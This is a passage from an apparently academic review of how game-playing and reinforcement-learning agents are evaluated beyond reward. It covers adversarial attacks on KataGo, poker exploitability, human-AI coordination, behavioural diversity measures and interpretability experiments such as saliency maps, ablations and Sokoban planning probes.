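These win rates also depend on the attacker. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports a 27% win rate for a ring attack on the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. A different attacker won 56% against the May 2024 network with the same amount of search, although the newer network had trained on more attacks. This doesn't show that KataGo had become weaker. A low win rate may only mean that nobody has yet trained a more effective attacker.

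In the version they published in April 2025, Tseng and colleagues reached the same conclusion, that none of the three defences withstands attackers who adapt to them. The newest network they attacked was from May 2024, so their results don't establish how well the KataGo of 2026 would resist such attacks.

A match in July 2026 tested KataGo against strong ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, as The Korea Times reports in *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin had chosen the handicap, worth about 18 points, because humans cannot beat AI in an even game, according to Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Pelrine, by contrast, had been able to give an earlier version nine stones. KataGo's strength against good ordinary play was a very poor guide to its strength against the ring attack.

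### Poker programs that lose more than they would by folding

Poker researchers had already found a large gap between match results and exploitability. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) studied two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and can bet any number of their remaining chips. The game was too large to solve, so leading programs solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes.

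Poker results are given in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets, and the small blind is half its size. A player who always folds pays the two blinds in turn, losing an average of 750 units per hand. At the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the winner of each match between two of the top three programs won by less than 24 units per hand.

Lisý and Bowling's method, local best response, needs access to the program's strategy. It starts by treating all possible private hands as equally likely. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would act that way with it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This gives an exact picture of what the program might hold. The method then picks its own action on the assumption that neither player will bet again. For a call, the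 expected gain is

w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling

where w is the chance of having the better hand at the end. For a raise, the method also counts the chance that the program folds. Since this is a legal way to play, its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

Slumbot, which came second in the competition, lost 4,020 units per hand, and Act1, which came third, lost 3,302. Two older programs from the University of Alberta lost even more. All four would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. The programs lost heavily even when the attacker used only bets that they had planned for, so most of the losses came from treating different hands as identical.

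Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, yet Act1 lost less to the new method. This is only weak evidence that Act1 is less exploitable, because both figures are lower bounds and one may be much further below the true value than the other. Against another program, the method lost 536 units per hand when limited to four actions, although a true best response with the same actions would have won 90. With 56 bet sizes, the method won 2,403.

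Exploitability would also be a poor choice as the only score. A program that folds every hand is less exploitable than any of the four, but every sensible opponent would beat it easily.

Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) report a worst-case measure alongside Elo in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, their benchmark for agents that learn StarCraft II from recordings of human games. Each trained agent plays a program built into the game and six reference agents. The researchers combine the win rates into an Elo rating and a figure they call robustness, which is one minus the agent's lowest win rate against a reference agent, so a lower figure is better, despite the name. If agents P and Q had played reference agents, P would get 0.95 and Q 0.35.

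This measure takes almost no extra work, because the games already exist, and it would distinguish P from Q. But nobody trained the reference agents to beat the agent being tested. KataGo could have done very well on such a measure against other strong Go programs and still lost to the ring attack.

### Partners in Overcooked and Hanabi

Worst-case performance is less interesting in a cooperative game, since a partner who does nothing can ruin any team's score. An agent's performance with the partners it will actually have, who are often people, matters more.

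Agents that train with copies of themselves can get perfect scores by following conventions that other players don't share. Suppose two cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen earn 10 points if they walk round it in the same direction and 0 if they collide. Five agents have learned to walk clockwise and five anticlockwise. Each scores 10 with a copy of itself. In cross-play, which pairs each agent with every other, only 20 of the 45 pairs walk in the same direction, and the average score is 4.4.

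*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) tested agents in a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make and serve soup. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with a simple model that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents trained with that model. A study with real people found the same pattern, though it was weaker. The agents that did better with people seemed to do so by adapting to their partners' play.

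The difference between real people and the model matters because later researchers also used models that imitate people to compare agents. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but they may exaggerate how misleading an agent's self-play score is.

A person may also want something that the score leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. An agent trained with a varied pool of self-play partners had met only partners that made onion soup, because onion soup earned the most reward. When a person who disliked onions tried to make tomato soup, the agent disrupted the plan. More self-play partners with different conventions would not have helped, since all would still have been trained to maximise the same reward.

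Scores can also fail to show which partner people prefer. In 2021, Siu and colleagues compared a learned agent with one that followed hand-written rules in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. People scored about equally well with either agent but clearly preferred the rule-based one.

Training with more varied partners can improve results with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested CoMeDi, a method that trains an agent to deal with several conventions. In one Overcooked kitchen, people averaged 3.25 points with an expert human partner, and CoMeDi was the only method to beat that score, though the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.045). The convention learned by ordinary self-play worked well in only half of the moments when the right move depended on the convention.

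*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens during training. Its method, CECP, did better than existing methods in cross-play and with imitations of people. The researchers also had 73 people play with agents from six methods, in random order, and asked them about their experience with each. This design is better than relying on self-play or imitations because it measures both the team's score and what the human partner thinks of the agent.

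### One chess network with two ratings

An agent's Elo rating can depend heavily on whether its opponents are people or programs. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict how the chess program Stockfish would evaluate each legal move. The network plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without looking ahead. It learned from labelled examples instead of rewards, but a reinforcement-learning agent's rating can depend on its opponents in the same way.

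On Lichess, the network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people. Against other programs it earned 2299. If both ratings were on the same scale, the 596-point difference would mean the network should score about 97% against itself.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations. First, people usually resign hopeless positions, but programs play on, and the network is bad at finishing games. It rates many winning moves as equally good and has no record of its earlier moves, so it may switch between plans and lose a won game. To reduce this problem, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves when the network rated all of them as almost certain to win. Second, people and programs seldom play each other on Lichess, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Third, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish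 more severely than people do.

The first and third explanations concern the network's play, while the second concerns only the rating scale. How much each contributes cannot be determined from the two ratings alone, and Ruoss and colleagues did not investigate further. Games between the network and opponents with established ratings in both groups would help separate the explanations.

The researchers anchored the scale of their own tournament to the network's lower rating, 2299, so its identical score there doesn't confirm that rating. Stockfish provides a better check. With 50 milliseconds for each possible move, it scored 2711 in the tournament and 2713 against programs on Lichess, so the two scales seem to agree.

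Later papers may quote only one of the ratings. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the network's 2895 next to 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, which come from a separate rating list for chess programs. The paper labels the sources, but the difference between the network's rating and either program's would be meaningless.

### How rare are worst-case opponents?

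One objection to focusing on exploitability is that most agents will rarely meet their worst opponents. KataGo's history gives this some support, because Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them, although Go players had used the program since 2019. If one opponent in a thousand used the ring attack and always won, KataGo's average win rate would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who wants a strong practice partner would probably find the average more useful.

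We also learn little from finding that *some* opponent can beat KataGo, because perfect play in Go is out of reach and every program must have weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues therefore ask how much computation an attacker needs, whether more search protects the program, and whether a person would make the same mistake. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds of defence had used less than 5% of the defended program's training computation, though that was still hundreds of days of graphics-processor time. Letting the defended program search more largely stopped the attacker. Other methods may need less computation, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which doesn't train an opponent but searches for situations an agent handles badly.

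But opponents can learn, so a weakness that was rarely exploited may be exploited often once people know about it. Finding the ring attack took more than 2,000 processor-days, but Pelrine learned it from game records alone, and others soon copied it. Incentives also matter. Few people gain much from beating a Go program, but a poker player could make a lot of money from a strategy that wins more than three big blinds per hand.

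The objection is much weaker for cooperative agents. The people in the Overcooked experiments were not trying to make the agents fail, yet agents trained by self-play still scored lower with them than with copies of themselves.

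## Observation and measurement of what agents do

Evaluators can also study behaviour without changing the environment or training an opponent. Every ordinary evaluation produces trajectories, from which evaluators can compute statistics that describe what the agent does.

### From a trajectory to a measure

Suppose that food grows in four patches, to the north, east, south and west, and that each visit to a patch earns 1 point. Two agents make eight visits each:

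- Agent A: N E N S N E N W
- Agent B: N N N N E E S W

Both have a return of 8. Both also make half of their visits to the north patch, a quarter to the east, and an eighth each to the south and west. Visit entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its visits:

H = − sum of p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of visits that go to each patch. For both agents, H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75. An agent that never left one patch would have an entropy of 0, and one that visited all four equally would have 2. Raising 2 to the power of H gives an effective number of patches, here 2^1.75, or about 3.4.

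Entropy doesn't depend on the order of visits, so it doesn't distinguish A from B. A count of repeats does, because agent A never visits the same patch twice in a row, while B does so in 4 of its 7 moves.

Researchers describe the shape of a path by the length of each step and the angle of each turn, which they can use to divide a long trajectory into phases such as searching and travelling. To learn what influences an agent's choices, they fit a regression model that predicts each choice from circumstances such as how much food the agent last saw in each patch.

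### Controllers that use only extreme commands

A simple count of actions is sometimes informative. A simulated robot's controller usually sends each joint a command between −1 and 1. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) tested controllers that could send only −1 or 1. These generally matched the return of ordinary controllers in tests with four learning algorithms on eight tasks, including balancing a pole and making a humanoid walk.

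Control theory helps to explain this. At any moment, the benefit of a command a is roughly k × a, where k depends on the robot's situation. Without a penalty on commands, the best command is 1 when k is positive and −1 when k is negative. If the reward function subtracts a² for each command, the benefit becomes k × a − a², and the best command is k/2, as long as that is between −1 and 1. Six of the eight tasks had no such penalty. In a pole-balancing task that did have one, the restricted controller swung the pole up and held it there, but continually lost reward because it couldn't send small commands.

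The researchers also sorted the ordinary controllers' commands into 11 bins, from lowest to highest. On several tasks, most of these commands were extreme too, so the ordinary controllers had learned much the same behaviour as the restricted ones. Their high returns did not reveal this behaviour. The finding complicates Cherep and colleagues' use of the study as an example of equal returns with substantially different behaviour.

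On a real robot, constant switching between extreme commands uses energy and wears out parts. Seyde and colleagues worked only in simulation, where controllers restricted to extreme commands were as robust to sensor noise and delays as ordinary ones. Penalizing large or abrupt commands made the movements smoother but only slightly more robust, and on a simulated four-legged robot it reduced the return measured by the original reward. When rewards were rare, the penalty stopped ordinary controllers from exploring, and they received no reward. A designer who notices extreme commands therefore can't always fix the problem by adding a penalty.

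### Foraging agents

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents much as biologists study foraging animals. They modified the game Craftax to make ForageWorld, where an agent has to survive on a 96 by 96 grid of cells. The agent starts in the middle and sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it. It eats cows, which appear at fixed places, wander off and become scarce where the agent has been eating. It drinks from lakes, which never run dry, and has to watch for predators, which chase it when they see it. It can sleep only when its energy is below half, and it can't move while asleep. Every episode has a new map and lasts until the agent dies or reaches 100,000 steps.

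The reward at each step is

0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

where the sign of a number is 1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. An agent with all four levels above 5 gets 0.5. The researchers write that the reward is positive only in that case, but by their formula an agent with two levels above 5 and two below still gets 0.1. Either way, the reward doesn't mention exploring, remembering places or returning to them.

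The agents learned with PPO and had a recurrent network, which passes 512 numbers from each step to the next. These numbers, called the hidden state, can serve as memory. In the experiments on food patches and memory, the agents were also trained to predict their position relative to the starting point.

On a new map, trained agents first walked in widening loops around the start, then began returning directly to food they had found. Software for studying animal movement divided their paths into short-, medium- and long-range phases, using step lengths and turning angles over seven steps at a time. Short-range movement clustered near food, and medium-range movement often coincided with predators. Agents that couldn't hurt predators moved in similar ways and survived about as long, so agents apparently survived more by avoiding predators than by fighting them.

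Early in training, the agents used a strategy the researchers call "fishing", staying still near the start for long periods. Around 20,000 training iterations, or 1.3 billion of the 3 billion steps, they abruptly began to travel farther, balance food against water better and make tools much more often, while their defence against predators began to improve gradually. The reward curves only partly showed these changes.

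The researchers pruned some agents' networks, removing about 90% of the connections, and their settings schedule this for step 20,000. If the agents in these measurements were pruned, pruning might have contributed to the sudden change. The researchers report that pruning left behaviour largely the same, which makes that explanation less likely.

### Which food patch an agent chooses

To study the agents' choices, Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked at where each agent was heading 50 steps before it ate. They fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 observations from five agents, predicting whether the agent chose a given patch. A positive coefficient means that the property made a patch more likely to be chosen:

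| Property of the patch | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 |
| Cows seen there | 0.531 |
| Error in the agent's prediction of its position there | 0.095 |
| Encounters with predators | −0.093 |
| Rate of eating there | −0.080 |
| Time spent there | −0.064 |
| Rate of drinking there | 0.007 |

Every coefficient except the last is statistically significant. The agents preferred patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and they tended to avoid patches with predators. (The researchers describe a mild preference for patches where the agent had stayed longer, but the negative coefficient implies the opposite.)

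However, the model predicts individual choices poorly. Its logarithmic loss is 0.629 per observation, against 0.693 for tossing a coin, so it leaves out most of what determined the choices. It also has no term for distance. A recently visited patch is probably close by, so the largest coefficient may partly reflect a preference for short walks. The regression is good evidence that agents' choices vary with several features of their past experience, but weaker evidence that they remember and weigh each one.

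### Position in the hidden state

The researchers then tested whether the hidden state contained information about the agent's past and future positions. For each time gap, they fitted a linear formula to predict position from the hidden state's 512 numbers, using the first three quarters of each episode for fitting and the rest for testing. The formulas predicted positions up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future better than a baseline derived from how far agents typically move. Accuracy improved over training, and one formula per time gap worked across many maps. The formulas recovered position relative to the starting point, but not relative to the agent's own orientation.

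Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as evidence that memory and planning emerged without an explicit model of the world. The claim about emergence needs qualifying, because the agents had been trained to predict their position. Without that training objective, decoding fell to chance and performance dropped in large arenas, but the agents moved in much the same way. Much of their organised movement therefore doesn't seem to depend on the position information found with the formulas.

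A prediction 50 steps ahead can also succeed even if the agent has no plan, for example if agents tend to keep walking in the same direction or regularly return to the start. Cherep and colleagues recall the animal psychologist Morgan's advice not to credit an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one could explain its behaviour, which seems sensible here. Decoding shows that information is present in the network, but only experiments that alter the network can show whether the agent uses it.

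### Seeing in all directions or only ahead

In another comparison, some agents could see only the rows of cells in front of them, much as many animals mostly see ahead, while the standard agents saw in all directions. The agents with the narrower view learned faster at first, perhaps because they had less information to process. The two groups ended up performing similarly, but the agents that saw only ahead began exploring far from their starting point earlier in training and often searched small areas more thoroughly.

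Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that final performance conceals major differences in behaviour. But they measured the behaviour of the forward-looking agents only in the early and middle parts of training. The two kinds of agent clearly learned in different ways, but they might have behaved more alike by the time their scores converged. Measuring both at the end of training would show whether they did.

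### Telling agents from people

Video game developers often want computer-controlled characters to move like people. In *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, Colbert and Saeedi (2022) asked whether ordinary performance measures could identify the ones that do. Two people and two programs collected coins in the same 40 mazes while avoiding enemies. One program was a reinforcement-learning agent. The other, called NavMesh after its route-finding method, knew where every coin was and always went to the nearest one.

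| Player | Coins collected | Share of maximum reward | Enemy attacks | Steps per maze segment | Walls hit per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 100% | 96.6% | 0.40 | 190 | 0.75 |
| Person 2 | 100% | 92.6% | 0.58 | 222 | 0.46 |
| Learned agent | 96% | 89.5% | 0.60 | 288 | 0.81 |
| NavMesh | 100% | 85.4% | 1.55 | 163 | 0.16 |

The researchers first present these results without saying which players are human and invite readers to guess, which is hard. The people earned the most reward, but a reward of 92.6% is not distinctively human, and on attacks the second person is closer to the learned agent than to the other person.

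Their alternative compares movement patterns. They cut each player's path into pieces of 4 to 32 steps and shift every piece to start at the same point. They then repeatedly sample pieces from two players and measure how far apart the samples are. As a reference, they do the same with samples drawn from both players' pieces mixed together. The result is a percentage, which at one setting is about 90% for players who move alike and close to 0% for players who move very differently.

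With pieces of 32 steps, the two people scored 77% when compared with each other. The learned agent scored 78% when compared with the people, and NavMesh scored 0%. The test therefore clearly separates NavMesh from people, but rates the learned agent about as similar to the two people as they are to each other. The learned agent still missed coins and took longer than either person, so similar movement doesn't imply similar performance. Two people are also too few to establish how much human players vary.

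A stronger check used recordings from an earlier study by Devlin and colleagues, in which two agents had learned to reach their targets about as reliably as people. Sixty human judges could pick out the real players, and when they compared the two agents directly, they chose the same one as more human-like 78% of the time. Colbert and Saeedi's test also ranked that agent higher, scoring it about 20% and the other about 8%. Two halves of the human recordings scored about 90%. The agreement is encouraging but limited evidence for the test, because a random ranking of two agents would match the judges' ranking half the time.

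### People and language models learning games

Recent comparisons of people with language models also measure repetition and variety. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which players choose which of six potions to brew and try to discover its recipe. After 144 free choices, players take a surprise test on all six recipes. A player who finds one recipe and repeats it can have nearly perfect accuracy until the test, but will then fail on the other five. The effective number of potions, a measure of variety, would be close to 1 for this player and 6 for one who tried them all equally.

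The researchers compared 175 people with five language models from 2025, running each model 50 times. People gradually explored and differed a lot from one another. Most models either kept using a single solution or performed surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model varied little. Asking models to reason first, or to act as a student in the study, helped only slightly.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, tested newer models on 20 text games with unfamiliar rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. To measure repetition, they compared the lists of actions from consecutive episodes:

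similarity = 2M / (length of first list + length of second list)

where M is the number of actions in matching runs. If a player goes left, left, up, right, down in one episode and left, left, right, down, up in the next, the runs "left, left" and "right, down" match. M is therefore 4, and the similarity is 8/10, or 0.8. On games that stayed the same between episodes, the average was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time and agents 22%.

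These figures come from the three people with the highest peak scores in each game and from one model, Claude Opus 5, with six ways of carrying experience between episodes. Choosing people by peak score makes new personal bests more likely in their records. One of the model's six setups carries nothing over, so that agent couldn't have deliberately avoided repeating itself. The 33% is only 13 cases out of 39, few enough that the difference could well be due to chance. Li and colleagues warn that the similarity formula measures repeated actions, not repeated strategies or poor exploration.

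Repetition can be a weakness or a strength. In a game about combining gems, one agent decided after a failed attempt never to combine third-tier gems, then kept repeating a plan worth 426 of a possible 791 points. But across all the games, Opus 5 running in the coding program Claude Code averaged 62.3 on a scale where 100 is a reference score, while the best human player in each game averaged 53.5. People's best single episodes were slightly better, but someone who needs reliable results might prefer the agent.

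In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) used measures that reflect strategy more closely. In a small version of Othello, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which often leaves them with fewer good moves later. The researchers found positions where flipping the most discs was clearly bad and counted how often the player chose a better move. They used similar measures for Four in a Row and for a game about trapping a cat.

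The analysis covered 32 people, each of whom played one of the games at least 11 times, and four kinds of language-model agent that played 128 episodes. People generally moved away from greedy play within the first ten games. In Four in a Row, all 12 players chose the solver's best move more often at the end than at the start. The agents also improved at times, but often lost their gains later. Their notes contained sensible advice, such as preserving future moves, but they didn't follow it consistently.

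### Measuring the variety of trajectories

In design or scientific discovery, users may want an agent to find many good solutions instead of repeating one, but average return doesn't distinguish between these behaviors.

The Vendi score, which *VendiRL* (2025) traces to ideas from ecology, estimates the effective number of different items in a sample. It starts from a table K of the similarity between every two items, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The table is divided by the number of items, n, and its eigenvalues λ (lambda) describe how the total divides among independent patterns. The eigenvalues sum to 1, and the score is

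Vendi score = exp(− sum of λ × ln λ)

For two trajectories with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if the trajectories have nothing in common, 1 if they are identical, and about 1.75 if s is 0.5. The score for agent A's eight patch visits is 3.4, the same effective number as before, when similarity is 1 for visits to the same patch and 0 for visits to different patches.

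Agent B also had the same number, since neither calculation considers order. *Beyond Reward Maximization*, a 2026 workshop paper, introduces the Temporal Vendi Score, which compares whole trajectories and accounts for the order of states and the time structure of the environment. The score ranked agents' diversity more reliably than standard measures in simple environments with a controlled number of ways to solve a problem. The paper then applies it to a larger environment with continuous movement.

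The result still depends on the definition of similarity. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026), which uses the ordinary Vendi score for generated images, compares them by features designed to ignore changes in colour and lighting. Recoloured copies of a picture therefore add little to the score, which suits someone who wants varied scenes but not someone who wants varied colours. Anyone comparing trajectories must similarly decide, for example, whether two robots that take the same route at different speeds have found different solutions.

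### Choosing and judging the measures

The choice of measures can also limit which environments researchers study. Guo and colleagues tried at least eight games and kept three in which they could define a tempting bad move and a better alternative. This made learning easy to interpret, but they acknowledge that some people may have learned things that their measures don't capture.

Comparing agents on many measures increases the risk of finding a difference by chance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded more than 30 variables at every step, which could be used to calculate hundreds of measures. If a researcher compares two identical agents on 20 independent measures, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the measures in advance or confirming a difference on new episodes.

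Watching a few trajectories is even less reliable. Cherep and colleagues call it good practice but warn that small samples are prone to confirmation bias. The evidence that ForageWorld agents resemble foraging insects, for instance, is a visual comparison of example paths. A stronger test would measure the loops in the paths of many agents and insects in the same way, and include agents that wander at random.

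Even a well-established difference in behaviour may not make one agent better. If patches need time to recover after each visit, agent A's route is the sensible one, because it always leaves a patch before coming back. If predators wait between the patches, agent B's is safer. Cherep and colleagues argue that how an agent works matters even to critics who care only about results, because it is often the best guide to the agent's results under new conditions. Whether that holds for a particular measure has to be tested. Extreme commands didn't predict failure under the disturbances that Seyde and colleagues simulated, but the fast, jerky controller that Raffin and colleagues moved from a simulator to a real robot could barely walk.

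## Experiments on the agent's network

Researchers have to examine or alter an agent's network to find out how it produces the agent's actions. A network consists of layers of units. For each observation, every unit calculates a number, called its activation, from the activations in the previous layer, and the last layer's activations determine the action.

### Four ways to study a network

Suppose a tiny network with two units plays Pong. Unit 1 holds the height of the ball, unit 2 holds the height of the opponent's paddle, and the network always moves its own paddle towards the height in unit 2. It plays well because the opponent's paddle follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found the same shortcut in real agents.

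Saliency maps are the kind of importance map that misled observers of Pong. To make one, a researcher blurs one small part of the screen at a time and records how much the network's output changes. For this Pong agent, blurring the opponent's paddle changes the output, but blurring the ball does not.

A probe is a formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts some fact from the activations. Probes recovered positions in ForageWorld, for example. A probe can predict the ball's height from unit 1, even though the network never uses that unit. It can also predict the ball's height almost perfectly from unit 2, because the two heights nearly always match.

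In an ablation, the researcher sets some activations to zero. Ablating unit 1 changes nothing and ablating unit 2 ruins the agent's play, so the agent needs unit 2. The result doesn't show what unit 2 represents. In a larger network, an unnatural zero can also disrupt later layers in ways that have little to do with the unit's normal role.

The most demanding test is to set a unit in the network to a chosen value and check whether the agent responds as predicted. If unit 2 represents the opponent's vertical position, setting it to the value for the top of the screen should make the agent move its paddle up, wherever the opponent really is. The test is demanding because few changes to the network would produce the predicted movement, whereas many kinds of damage make an agent play worse.

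### Saliency maps and the Pong "kill shot"

An early study of Atari agents, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, measured the importance of a patch of the screen as

S = ½ × sum over actions of (score before blurring − score after blurring)²

where the scores are the numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. If blurring changes the scores for up, down and stay from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 2 and 0, then S is 1.

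Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. After watching games, the researchers thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top, but the maps suggested otherwise. While the agent lined up the shot, its action depended mostly on its own paddle and little on anything else on the screen, even the ball. After the shot, the ball dominated the map. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game is predictable, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent.

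The maps are weaker evidence for this than the researchers suggest. They blurred only the latest frame, so the agent could have been relying on its memory of the ball from earlier frames. They also write that nobody could have found the explanation only by observing behaviour. That may be true of watching ordinary games, but an experimenter could have made the opponent less predictable and checked whether the kill shot still worked.

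In another experiment, the researchers knew in advance which agents had access to hints. They trained all the agents to imitate an expert, but some saw pixels at the top of the screen that gave away the expert's most likely move, while control agents saw random pixels there. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly differed. The researchers then showed videos of one agent of each kind to 31 students and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 11 students chose the control agent and 15 chose the one that relied on the hints. After seeing the maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 chose the other.

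People can also read too much into saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined the popular claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels in the wall. Their agent's map highlighted the area around a tunnel, as the claim predicts. But when they reflected the bricks from left to right, the highlighting did not move to the new tunnel in the same way, even when they also reflected the ball and paddle. The agent may have learned to dig on one side without learning a general concept of a tunnel. They also surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, only three of which were backed by further evidence. They recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the game.

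### Damaging a network on purpose

Meyes and colleagues used ablation, a method inspired by neuroscience. They trained agents on three simulated tasks: swinging up and balancing a pole hinged to a cart, swinging up a pendulum without a cart, and balancing a pole on a cart. The network that chose the actions had 400 units in its first layer and 300 in its second.

In each test, they set a block of neighbouring units in one layer to zero for a whole episode. The blocks covered from 5% to 90% of the layer, and the researchers shifted them along it in steps of 10 units. A block of 30% of the first layer, for example, covers 120 units and fits in 29 positions. On average, the return fell as the blocks grew, but how fast it fell depended on the layer and the task:

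| Task | Damage to first layer | Damage to second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up pole on cart | Slow, steady fall | Sharp fall even with small blocks |
| Swing up pendulum | Slow, steady fall | Little effect up to a third of units |
| Balance pole on cart | Generally no effect up to half of units | Sharp fall even with small blocks |

Both swing-up tasks depend on the first layer and both cart tasks on the second. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing a pole up and the second how to control the cart. The table fits this interpretation, but it compares networks trained separately on different tasks, with one agent for each. Another agent trained on the same task might use its layers differently, and the researchers say their results may not carry over to other networks.

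Some ablations raised the return above that of the undamaged agent, mostly on the pendulum task, where ablating a second-layer block often either helped or made little difference. The researchers think that some units compete with one another, so removing one side helps. The higher returns could also be due to chance, because they describe recording one episode per ablation. With so many ablations, a few would probably score higher because the episode happened to go well. Repeating those ablations over many episodes would show whether chance explains the gains.

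The study's aim was to look beyond reward, but its main measure of damage is still the return. In its cart swing-up task, two damaged agents each earned about half the normal return but behaved differently. One kept dropping the pole and swinging it up again, while the other let the pole spin at high speed until the episode ended.

To follow such failures over time, the researchers reduced each layer's activations at every time step to a point on a two-dimensional map. For the undamaged agent, the points followed one path during the swing-up and jumped to another when the agent began to steady the pole. During balancing, they alternated between two paths, one for each direction of the cart. For the agent that kept dropping the pole, the points drifted slightly from the normal path at the start and left it completely soon after the first swing-up.

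The researchers also measured how strongly each unit's activation correlated with the action. Strong correlations were associated with low returns in the cart tasks but with high returns in the pendulum task. The researchers revised their hypothesis to fit each task, so the pattern needs testing on new agents.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

More recently, researchers have studied whether game-playing networks plan ahead. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Some agents trained without an explicit model of the game solve more levels if they have to wait before moving. They might be using the time to plan, but behaviour alone can't rule out other explanations.

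Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such an agent. Its network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, or that the agent would never do so. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate while the researchers held the agent still for five steps.

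To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long way to the same result. The agent normally took the short one. At chosen squares, they changed the activations as follows:

new activations = old activations + the probe's weights for the desired prediction

They wrote "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success if the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they added the weights of untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size. Each type of test used 200 levels:

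| Route rewritten | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random probes succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the long one more attractive. The trained probes still did much better, especially in the third layer, which is strong evidence that the decoded routes guide the agent. The evidence that the agent *evaluates* its routes is less systematic, consisting largely of examples in which a route runs into a problem and then changes.

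In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a simpler description of a network with the same design. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation per square. Of the 96 channels, 59 represented planned paths. For instance, high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there.

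When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The difference isn't only due to the number of channels erased, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%. Writing new values into the box channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for earlier probes. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan, just as a probe in the tiny Pong network could read the ball's height from the wrong unit.

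The researchers also worked out much of the planning method from the network's weights. The network extends paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Negative activations at obstacles spread back along a blocked path and remove it, and competing paths suppress each other until only the strongest remains. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

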